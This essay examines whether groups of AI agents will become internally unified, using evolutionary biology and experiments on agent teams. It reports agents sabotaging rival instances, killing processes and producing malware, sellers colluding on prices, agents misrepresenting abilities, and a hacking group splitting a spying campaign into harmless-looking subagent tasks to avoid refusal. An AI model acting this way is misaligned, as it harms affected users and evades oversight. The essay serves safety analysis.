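# Whether AI collectives will become internally unified: the pressures of competition, joint training and conflict suppression

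## The question: can a divided AI collective stay divided?

An AI collective is a group of interacting AI agents whose joint behaviour has effects that no single agent would have. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, in which it takes a step, such as editing a file or running a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. Developers now run such agents in groups whose parts often disagree, compete or get in each other's way. Some people see this disunity as a protection, because a divided group should find it harder to pursue a harmful aim than a united one. This protection is reliable only if the disunity lasts, and pressures such as competition, joint training and the suppression of conflict could remove it.

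### Disunity in a shared codebase

Suppose a company wants to add a feature to a large program. It gives the job to one agent, the orchestrator, which divides the work among subagents that each do their part and report back. All of these agents may run on the same model, but each is a separate instance, a running copy of the model with its own instructions and context (the text it can see while it works). One subagent writes a function that looks up records, and another writes the code that calls it. The function returns a list, but the calling code expects a dictionary, a structure in which each entry has a name. The program does not work, even though each half is sound on its own and the two merge cleanly.

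The list and the dictionary are an example from Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, who measured what such division costs. They assembled 155 pairs of programming requirements, each pair chosen so that a single solution could satisfy both. In 85 of the pairs the two requirements compete for the same piece of code. One agent running Claude Opus 4.8, given both requirements, met both in 62% of these cases. Two agents on the same model, working at the same time with one requirement each and no knowledge of the other, met both in 16%. In the remaining 70 pairs, where the two halves only had to agree on an interface, success fell from 86% to 57%. The model was the same throughout, so the loss comes from dividing the work. (The pairs of agents had no orchestrator, which might have seen some of the clashes coming.)

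Letting the agents talk does not fix this. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave paired coding agents a message channel. The agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises to each other, and held wrong beliefs about what their partner was doing. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) found that 78% of the work in one comparison repeated a teammate's task. That figure dropped to zero once the agents had a shared log of who was doing what.

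In all these cases one piece of software could have satisfied everybody, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment where that was impossible. Three instances of one model were assigned to port the same Python program, each to a different language. None knew at first that the others existed, and they soon took one another for saboteurs. They disabled rival accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes.

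An AI collective can be divided because its members fail to act together, which more skill might fix, or because their aims persistently conflict, which skill alone does not resolve. Developers can work on either problem through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends on the team's result, training favours whatever makes the team succeed.

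### Cooperation and conflict on separate axes

To judge when a group amounts to one thing, the evolutionary biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed in *Beyond society* (2009) that an organism is any entity whose parts cooperate a great deal and conflict very little. They call the degree to which a group fits this description its organismality. In a Rice University release about the paper, *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009), Strassmann explains that the opposite of high cooperation is no cooperation, rather than conflict. Cooperation and conflict are therefore measured on separate axes, which gives four categories. Organisms have much cooperation and little conflict, societies have much of both, simple groups have little of either, and competitors, such as lions and gazelles, have conflict without cooperation.

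| Case | Cooperation | Conflict | Region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd on a station platform | Low | Low | Simple group |
| Firm | High | High | Society |
| Honeybee colony | High | Low | Organism |
| Animal body | High | Low | Organism |

The colony and the body come from the biologists' charts. I added the crowd and the firm by analogy with cases that Queller and Strassmann put in the same regions in *What is an organism?*. The crowd corresponds to a clone of aphids, which live together with little conflict and do little for one another. The firm corresponds to a human city, which needs constant cooperation but has too much conflict to count as an organism. Even the honeybee colony is a matter of degree, since Strassmann and Queller (2007) point out in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* that insect workers sometimes try to produce sons of their own.

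Groups of AI agents also fall at different points on this map. Agents that each scan a separate piece of code for security flaws, without exchanging anything, form a simple group. The three instances with three target languages were competitors. An orchestrator and subagents whose work fits together without friction would be near the organism corner. Queller and Strassmann describe two routes to that corner. Societies reach it by losing conflict, as honeybees did, and simple groups reach it by gaining cooperation, as the alga *Volvox* did. A shared log or a better message channel moves an AI collective along the second route, but may do nothing to reduce conflict between its agents' aims.

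*Beyond society* also lists traits that an organism does not need, including physical contact between its parts, high relatedness and membership in one species. By that standard, an AI collective could be highly unified even if its instances run in different data centres and on different models.

The charts record only actual conflict, which shows in behaviour. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, distinguishes this from potential conflict, which exists whenever the best outcome for one party differs from the best outcome for another. Honeybee workers with different fathers would benefit from raising different sisters as queens, but they don't fight over it because they cannot tell full sisters from half-sisters. A peaceful collective may therefore be one whose members have conflicting interests but lack the information to act on them. A group's place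 on the map can also change. Díaz‐Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual organismality*, describe how young honeybee queens fight to the death when a colony reproduces, after which the colony cooperates closely under the winner.

In biology, a major transition is the evolutionary change in which units that once reproduced alone become parts of a new, larger individual. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for this: the parts can now replicate only within the larger unit, and conflict inside it is negligible. Honeybees meet both. Social aphids have negligible conflict but can still breed without their helpers, *Melipona* bees depend on one another but have too much conflict, and humans meet neither condition, so a cooperative group is not necessarily becoming an organism. The definition fits AI only by analogy,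 because people and programs start AI instances, which do not reproduce. A unified AI collective, in this sense, would have parts that no longer function alone and have no interests apart from those of the whole. Whether AI collectives face pressure to become like this depends partly on whether success is decided among whole groups or among their members.

### Three grades of unification

A collective can become less divided in three ways, which need not happen together. Its parts can coordinate, each fitting its actions to what the others do. Their interests can align, so that the outcome that is best for the whole is also best for each part, by that part's own measure. They can also come to share one set of goals, so that they all aim at the same outcomes and would continue to do so if separated.

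An experiment by Anthropic shows coordinated action, the first grade, without the other two. Three to eight agents played sellers in a Bertrand game, a standard model of competition in which sellers of the same good set prices and buyers go to the cheapest. Every seller paid the same wholesale price. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. But each seller would have gained by taking the others' customers, so they had no common interest in the full sense, and each seller's goal was its own profit.

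Agents can likewise have a common interest without sharing one set of goals. Two agents might work for different firms under a contract that pays both firms only if a joint product ships. While the contract holds, neither agent has a reason to hinder the other. Once it ends, their interests diverge, because the payment terms, not the agents' own goals, had aligned them.

Copies of one model do not automatically have the third grade. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses collectives of systems with general human-level ability, names copies of a single base agent as the extreme case of a group coordinated on goals. But the three instances that fought over a programming language were also copies. Their goals came from their instructions, and they sabotaged one another despite having identical weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model). Shared weights may still give instances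 similar underlying habits and values, but that is weaker than sharing one set of goals.

Even the lowest grade of unity can matter for safety. The sellers' customers paid more even though no seller had adopted a collective goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the more general worry that several simple systems could inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose capabilities and goals differ from those of every member.

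### The safety argument in premises

The claim that disunity protects people, but only for a time, can be set out like this:

1. Disunity in an AI collective hinders harmful joint action, because some parts refuse, report the others, obstruct them or fail to coordinate.
2. Certain pressures reduce disunity.
3. Nothing of equal strength restores it.
4. So the protection that disunity gives is temporary.

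A version of the second premise predates today's AI agents. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that evolutionary pressures on software copies of human brains would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought the greater capacities and internal coordination of such groups could make them more likely to override human values. Robin Hanson's commentary, *Shulman On Superorgs*, reduces the abstract part of the case to three claims: coordination can bring huge gains, shared values make it easier, and installing shared values takes little effort.

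Premise 1 combines mechanisms that work differently. Miscoordination slows a harmful plan even if every part is willing, but refusal, reporting and obstruction require a part that knows the plan and objects to it. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 avoided this kind of resistance. It used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave these to other Claude subagents. Any objection the subagents might have had stayed potential, in Bourke's sense, because none of them saw the whole plan.

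The objectors must also decide differently from the rest. If each of 40 agents had an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If all 40 always made the same decision, the chance would be 5%. Real groups lie somewhere between, though copies of one model can make very similar choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a code branch.

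Both experiments with agent teams and real incidents bear on premise 1. The most important incident so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *The Hermon Moment* (2026), a philosophical paper on the incident, notes that some agents obeyed the collective's prescriptions and others disobeyed. However, Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent went beyond disobedience and tried to report or stop the group. He cautions against giving this too much weight, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those most likely to object may never have seen it.

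The evidence on premise 2 is more varied. It includes evolutionary theory about competition between groups, results from training agents on joint rewards, and studies of agents that share weights, police one another, bargain, or organise themselves. Much of it concerns only coordinated action. For example, a finding that newer models combine their code with fewer clashes shows that miscoordination is declining, but leaves open whether an agent would still object to a plan. The argument works only if the pressures in premise 2 remove the particular kind of disunity that protects in premise 1.

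Premise 3 compares strengths, so a single example of persistent conflict does not refute it. The relevant evidence includes the conflict that persists inside even well-integrated organisms and the divisions that developers build in on purpose. Anderson, for example, recommends that the model monitoring a group of agents should come from a different model family than the agents themselves. If developers maintain such divisions despite pressure for efficiency, premise 3 is false where it matters most. Even if all three premises hold, "temporary" in the conclusion could mean months or decades, which call for very different responses.

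### Harm from disunity itself

The opposite worry is that the conflict itself does the damage, which would make disunity a poor safeguard for people whose systems the agents share. The agents in Anthropic's language experiment had an ordinary engineering task, but they produced self-replicating malware while fighting each other. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model either ended with one agent locking out the rest or did not end. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though Mythos-class models often locked their rivals out before making peace.

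Milder forms of division also have drawbacks. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of users who shared resources such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four test environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Agents stalled as teams grew, and some overrode other people's requests. Shulman acknowledged that the superorganisms he feared could also make global coordination problems easier to solve.

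This worry is compatible with the safety argument, because conflict can stop both harmful and harmless plans. The owners of agent systems presumably have far more harmless plans than harmful ones. They see the projects that conflict ruins, but they may never notice an attack that failed because its participants could not agree. So they have a constant reason to remove conflict wherever they find it, which makes premise 2 more plausible even if nobody sets out to build a unified collective.

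## Competition between collectives and when it favours unity

AI collectives could become more united even if no owner resolved conflicts between agents. Suppose companies keep the agent systems that work well and drop those that work badly. If united systems work better, they will make up a growing share of the systems in use. Biologists call this selection between groups. It usually runs alongside selection within groups, where members of the same group compete with one another, and the two can favour opposite behaviour. For example, a member that shirks may do better than its teammates while its team does worse than other teams.

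### Two levels of selection in one equation

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price worked out how to add these two effects together. Take a population of equally large groups in which each member either cooperates or does not, and let a member's fitness be the number of offspring it leaves. The change in the share of cooperators over one generation then follows from

w̄ Δp = Cov(wₖ, pₖ) + E[Covₖ(wᵢ, pᵢ)]

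- Δp is the change in the share of cooperators across the whole population, and w̄ is the average fitness of all its members.
- Cov(wₖ, pₖ) is the between-group term. Here pₖ is the share of cooperators in group k and wₖ is the average fitness in that group. The covariance is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more offspring per member.
- E[Covₖ(wᵢ, pᵢ)] is the within-group term. Here pᵢ is 1 for a member that cooperates and 0 for one that doesn't, and wᵢ is that member's own fitness. The covariance inside a group is negative if cooperators leave fewer offspring than their groupmates, and E takes the average over all groups.

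The full equation has one more term, for offspring that differ from their parents. I assume that cooperators have only cooperating offspring, which makes this term zero.

For example, suppose there are two groups of ten. Group A has eight cooperators and group B has two. Everyone benefits from the cooperators in their own group, so each member has a fitness of 1 + 3p, where p is the group's share of cooperators. Cooperators have 0.5 subtracted from their fitness for their effort.

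| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cooperators at the start | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 2.9 | 1.1 | |
| Fitness of a non-cooperator | 3.4 | 1.6 | |
| Total offspring | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 23.2 | 2.2 | 25.4 |
| Share of cooperators afterwards | 0.773 | 0.147 | 0.564 |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups, but their overall share rises from 0.500 to 0.564 because most cooperators live in group A, which leaves twice as many offspring as group B. In the equation, the between-group covariance is 0.225 and the within-group covariance averages −0.08. Dividing both by the average fitness of 2.25 gives a gain of 0.100 from selection between groups and a loss of 0.036 from selection within them.

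The outcome depends on how unevenly the cooperators are split between the groups. If group A had seven cooperators and group B three, the cooperators' overall share would fall slightly, to 0.498. If each had five, the groups would do equally well, so the between-group term would be zero and the share would fall to 0.444.

The gain also doesn't last on its own. If groups A and B keep growing separately under the same rules, the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 0.65 after three generations and then declines. By then nearly everyone lives in group A, where non-cooperators still have the advantage. Cooperation can keep rising only if something keeps creating new differences between groups or removes the advantage non-cooperators have within them.

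Price's equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any population and can't by itself predict whether AI collectives will unite. But it shows what to measure: how much collectives differ, how much those differences affect their success, and how much an agent can gain at its own collective's expense.

### Hens and robots

The best-known demonstration of selection between groups comes from poultry breeding. Laying hens that share a cage peck each other, often fatally, and farmers commonly trim their beaks to limit the damage. A breeder who selects the best layers individually may end up with hens that lay well because they bully their cagemates. William Muir instead housed the daughters of each cock together in a cage and kept or rejected the whole family based on the cage's joint record, as he described in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996).

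Annual mortality in the group cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Annual egg production per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. This was mostly because hens lived longer, with average survival rising from 169 to 348 days, but the rate of laying also rose.

Muir kept his comparison hens in single cages, so the experiment does not show how a line bred by selecting individual birds would have done in group cages. The hens that shared a cage were also sisters or half-sisters, and relatedness can itself favour cooperation. Still, the change was so large and fast that it is hard to dismiss selection on whole cages as too weak to matter.

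The hens became peaceful without becoming cooperative. Laying eggs takes no cooperation, and Queller and Strassmann would call a cage of hens that leave each other alone a simple group. Muir selected for egg production and survival, which removed the conflict that reduced both but did not favour cooperation.

In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) evolved control programs for simulated robots that foraged in teams of ten by pushing objects. Some teams consisted of clones, which all ran the same program, and others were mixed. The researchers bred from either the best teams or the best individual robots. They compared the four resulting breeding regimes on three kinds of task: one that a robot could do alone, one that required robots to work together, and one that required a robot to give up its own gains for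 the team's benefit.

Mixed teams with selection on individual robots did best when robots could forage alone, while teams of clones did best when the task required sacrifice. Sacrifice evolves more easily among clones because a robot that gives something up helps other robots running the same program, so the within-group term in Price's equation is zero. But a population of clone teams tries out fewer different programs than a population of mixed teams with the same number of robots, which is a disadvantage when the task does not need cooperation.

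### What selection between groups needs

Selection between groups can make them more united only if they differ in ways that affect their success. New groups must also inherit the organisation of the successful ones, since otherwise that organisation is lost when the group ends. Finally, selection inside groups must be slow or weak enough that cheats do not take over before the group has reproduced.

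A model of the origin of life shows how much these conditions matter. *The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) describes simulations of protocells, primitive compartments that grow and divide. Some contain replicators, molecules that copy themselves using the cell's resources. Helpful replicators make the cell more likely to reproduce, while parasitic ones only use up its resources. When replicators could copy themselves many times between cell divisions, the parasites multiplied fastest and used up their hosts' resources. All the protocells with replicators died out, leaving only the empty ones.

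When each replicator copied itself only once per cell division, the result reversed. Protocells with replicators outcompeted the empty ones and eventually contained only helpful replicators. This also depended on protocells dividing their contents at random, which by chance gave some daughter cells only helpful replicators. These cells did best. The limit on replication kept selection within groups weak, and random division created differences between groups.

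Muir provided such an arrangement for his hens, so they did not have to evolve one. The families differed, he bred from whole families, and no hen could leave more offspring than her cagemates by pecking them to death. Rainey (2023) argues more generally, in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, that outside structures can impose heritable differences in fitness on groups that have no mechanism of their own for reproducing as units. He is writing about a possible union of humans and AI devices, but a company that runs many agent teams could provide the same kind of structure.

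### Copying, dropping and retraining agent systems

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that a market can shape agents without anyone designing the result. They gave populations of 20 agents one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task. Agents earned money for each answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt.

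In one market, where wrong answers carried a heavy fine, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% on average over ten runs. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine but agents paid for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% as the prompts came to include instructions not to show any working. The agents knew nothing about payments or bankruptcy and received no feedback, so they could not have been adapting to the market on purpose.

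In a control, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone may have pushed prompts towards more careful work. Accuracy was still significantly higher under the fines, so selection explains at least part of the rise in that condition.

The agents in this experiment never interacted, so it provides no direct evidence about unity. But the same procedure would work on teams. A company could keep several designs for a team of coding agents, differing in their prompts, division of labour and rules for sharing information, and replace the least profitable designs with variants of the most profitable ones. Engineers already do something like this by hand when they try out configurations and copy the ones that work.

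The clearest advantage AI collectives have over earlier kinds of organisation is that they are easy to copy. A team of agents consists largely of files: model weights, prompts, tool settings and the code that passes messages between agents. Anyone with access to these files can copy them exactly, in minutes, as many times as they can pay for.

Human firms are much harder to copy than AI collectives. Much of what makes a firm work is its employees' habits, trust in one another and unwritten knowledge. Intel found it so difficult to tell which details of a chip factory mattered that it adopted a policy called Copy Exactly, under which new factories duplicated everything about a working one that might affect the product. Most firms cannot copy their own branches this closely, let alone a competitor's.

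Chad Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Differences in organisation are only one cause of this gap, but it is hard to see how such a large gap could persist if good organisation spread easily. Competition has weeded out firms for centuries without turning the survivors into anything like organisms, and poor copying of good organisation is probably part of the reason.

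Copying an AI collective is not perfect either. A team that does well on one company's code may depend on that company's tools and records, which a buyer elsewhere doesn't get. When a developer replaces the underlying model with a retrained one, every team that runs on it changes at once, and an arrangement that suited the old model may not suit the new one. If models change every few months, a successful way of organising a team may not last long enough to spread unless developers train the new model to work within it.

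Developers can easily create differences between collectives by testing thousands of configurations, but those differences are also easy to lose. Many developers will use the same few models and popular frameworks, and strong selection then narrows the range further. In the market that charged for tokens, Pilgrim and colleagues found that the whole final population descended from a single founding agent in eight of ten runs, which never happened in the control. Evolution did not stop, because rewording kept producing new variants, but selection between groups has little to act on once a market has settled on one way of organising agents.

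Selection inside AI collectives is usually weak, because instances cannot normally copy themselves at their teammates' expense. An instance that takes credit for another's work does not get copied more as a result, and it often stops running when the task ends. Human employees, by contrast, compete for promotion and have careers that outlast their teams. A manager who looks good while the department suffers can take that reputation to another firm.

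However, owners can easily bring such competition back. They might run a marketplace where customers hire agents one at a time, or give more work to whichever member of a team has the best individual record. An agent could then gain by claiming easy tasks or withholding information. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions between rounds. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

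Selection on individuals does not always reduce cooperation. In another experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues describe, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game in which they could give resources to one another. The more successful half survived each round of selection and passed advice to the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among agents built on GPT-4o. These models are old, and the experiment had no control to rule out drift in how agents wrote their strategies. Still, the result suggests that the same selection rules can have opposite effects on different models.

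Overall, AI collectives meet the conditions for selection between groups better than firms do, mainly because they can be copied accurately and their members have no careers. They meet these conditions best when one owner compares whole teams, and worst when agents compete individually for customers.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

Some researchers doubt that AI systems undergo evolution in any worrying sense, and a dispute over this appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. In April, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper there on what they call evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, which The Living Library reprinted, describes two ways this could happen. In "breeder" scenarios, humans decide what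 counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider ecosystems the more dangerous of the two, because selfish replication in them reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts one of their examples, Tierra, a digital world built more than 30 years ago in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon evolved that used their neighbours' copying code. Cooperative programs appeared later, and cheats invaded them too.

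The paper doesn't treat breeding as safe either. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which do not help a cow escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more intelligent system may become better at deceiving its breeders and avoiding their control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release about the paper. The paper recommends that people keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

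The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal in July. He and Simon Friederich had already argued in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that today's AI systems are domesticated, but would become a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Boudry's reply is a shortened version of his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

Boudry's essay considers the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites itself, which the other side had treated as a step towards open-ended evolution. He points out that people chose the coding tests that decide which versions have descendants. He also rejects the argument that control disappears once many users copy and modify AI systems for their own purposes. Thousands of people with different tastes bred dogs and crops without any central plan, and that was still domestication. He thinks such variety, if anything,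 makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. He adds that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI systems can only judge them by their behaviour, and that such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. They argued that, given the stakes, regulators should act before the danger becomes obvious. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have nearly always judged animals by what they could see, without knowing any genetics, and that excessive caution about a technology also harms people. He does support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

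I think Boudry is mostly right about how AI systems reproduce today. People decide which ones to train, copy and retire, and the experiments on self-copying show only that AI systems can copy themselves, not that a population of them survives by doing so. But this is much less reassuring about unification than about selfishness. Muir's hens were highly domesticated and he controlled their breeding, yet selecting whole cages still removed most of the deadly conflict among them. If the owners of AI collectives select whole teams by their results, they are also selecting for unity wherever it improves those results, even if none of them intends to.

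An ecosystem of self-copying agents, the future that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear most, could leave AI collectives more divided than careful human breeding would, though hardly safer. If any agent can copy itself, cheats can spread inside a collective faster than collectives can replace one another, much like the parasites in Koonin's protocells. Such a population would become unified only if whole groups began to reproduce together and kept their members from multiplying independently.

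Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. For studying unification, it would help to measure who or what decides to make a copy, since this would show how much control people have. It would also help to measure whether that person or program copies single agents or whole teams, which would show whether selection acts mostly between collectives or mostly within them.

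### Where unity pays

Buyers choosing an agent system see its finished work, errors, delays and bills, but not how united it is. A more united collective therefore has an advantage only if its unity improves these things enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

Suppose one collective has its agents check constantly with one another. It charges $10 per job and fails at 10% of jobs. Another lets its agents work separately, charges $6 and fails at 20%. If a failed job costs the buyer $100, the expected cost per job is $20 with the first collective and $26 with the second. If a failure costs only $10, the figures are $11 and $8, so the buyer should choose the less united collective. The two are equally good when a failure costs $40. Real numbers will vary by task, and experiments on present agent systems give some idea of where division does harm and where it helps.

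Even where unity gives a collective an advantage, a limited degree of it may be enough. If agents write code that doesn't fit together, selection will favour designs that coordinate better. It will favour a common interest only if conflicting interests also harm the work, and one shared set of goals only if that works better or more cheaply than a good set of rules. This is one reason to be careful with Shulman's prediction that competition would favour superorganisms whose members sacrifice themselves for the group. Agents that already give up their own runs without complaint may not need any deeper loyalty to be profitable.

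Selecting for performance can also change traits that nobody is selecting for. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the market charged for tokens, and accuracy at arithmetic collapsed because the model needed those tokens to work out the answer. An agent's willingness to object to a harmful plan could disappear the same way. Most jobs are harmless, so this willingness would rarely affect a collective's results. But if the agents most ready to object also ask more questions and stop more ordinary jobs, owners who select for speed will gradually lose them, without wanting to and perhaps without noticing.

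Owners can prevent this by putting harmful plans into the trial jobs and dropping the collectives in which no agent objects. Objecting would then be part of the performance they select for. This would be domestication in Boudry's sense, and it would work only as long as agents can't tell the trials from real jobs.

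## What disunity costs and what it buys in present agent systems

To test whether division makes agents' work worse, researchers have compared agents that can talk to each other with agents that can't, and teams with a single agent that does the whole job. Some teams outperformed the single agent by 80%, while others had less than a third of its success rate. Much of the difference depends on whether the parts of the job can be done separately.

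### Work that splits into separate parts

Searching software for security flaws suits a divided group, because an agent that misses a flaw in one file does not spoil the search in another. Anthropic tested whether cooperation still helps by setting 45 agents to work on 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

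With Claude Mythos Preview, the agents on the forum found 266 flaws in 27 million tokens, or 9.9 per million, while the independent agents found 21 in 6.5 million, or 3.2 per million. Much of this threefold difference probably came from letting the forum agents choose where to search, rather than from cooperation. The independent agents were told to concentrate on each project's core directories, and roughly half of the 266 flaws lay elsewhere. Within the core directories, the two methods needed a similar number of tokens per flaw. An owner could let agents choose where to search without giving them a forum, although agents on the same model might then all choose the same places.

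Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the agents on the forum missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. An owner who worries about missed flaws has good reason to run both searches.

Cooperation may become more useful as models improve. The agents on the forum built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that such cooperation will eventually beat uncoordinated search. Anderson argues that coordination already matters more in a real attack, because many agents working at once can do more before the defenders respond, and an agent that finds one weakness can tell another where to look for the next. If he is right, attackers gain more from a united group than companies that only scan code do.

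A broader comparison also found that separable work needs little communication. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget for each design. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- isolated agents, whose answers a final step simply joined together
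- subagents under an orchestrator
- peers who debated until they agreed
- subagents under an orchestrator who could also talk to one another

A single agent succeeded at 34.9% of financial analysis tasks, while orchestrated teams succeeded at 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. Agents can study a company's filings, news and operations separately, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. Teams of agents working in isolation still gained 57% over a single agent, so about 70% of the benefit required no communication between the agents that did the research.

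### Work in which the parts depend on each other

Teams did much worse on the other five kinds of task. The table gives each team's success rate relative to a single agent's, so −50% means the team succeeded half as often.

| Task | Single agent's success | Best team result reported | Worst team result reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
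| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across all tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the command-line and software tasks, each combination of model and design had only 20 test cases, so individual results could easily be off by 20 percentage points. But the contrast between financial analysis and planning is too large to be due to chance.

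The planning task shows where the losses come from. To make a wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item in three turns. An orchestrated team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team then used much of its fixed budget on messages instead of thinking.

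Adding agents can make performance on interdependent work even worse. In a small trial on 46 coding tasks, Khatua and colleagues found that success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. Their messages reduced clashes between edits but did not raise the success rate, because the agents agreed on who would change which lines but not on what the code should do. For example, two agents could still choose incompatible values for the same setting.

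The best team size depends on the job and on what the owner is paying for. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes app-building experiments in which token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, total token use kept rising and each extra agent saved less. These figures measure token use rather than quality, so they don't contradict the steep losses with three or four agents in the coding trial.

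Newer models coordinate better on such work, but in different ways. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents proposed changes through pull requests, which are requests to merge new code into the shared version. Anthropic tracked how many of these the group merged and how much agents worked on files that others had also written.

Groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files but left most of their work unmerged. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but completed few, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but mainly by keeping to separate files, with the typical agent writing nearly all the code in its own. Only groups running Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of merging with a fair amount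 of shared code.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents kept to their own files, which made an interdependent job more like a parallel one. They clashed less often without having to understand one another's work. Owners who select for fewer clashes may therefore get collectives whose agents are better at working separately, at least on jobs that can be divided this way. Separate files don't help when two requirements compete for the same piece of code, as in the experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, where even two Opus 4.8 agents usually failed.

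The game experiment is weaker evidence that better coordination improves the product. Every group's game was bad, with a baffling interface and a pace unsuited to human players. Neither assigning roles nor appointing one agent as chief executive made much difference. An owner judging only by the games would have had little reason to prefer Sonnet 5.

### Replacing the team with one agent

Owners who want to avoid the costs of coordination can also give the whole job to one agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a mathematical reason to expect this to work. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team would write from C. Then

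I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Messages written from C can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An agent that has C could always write the same messages itself and then answer from them, so in principle it can do at least as well as the team.

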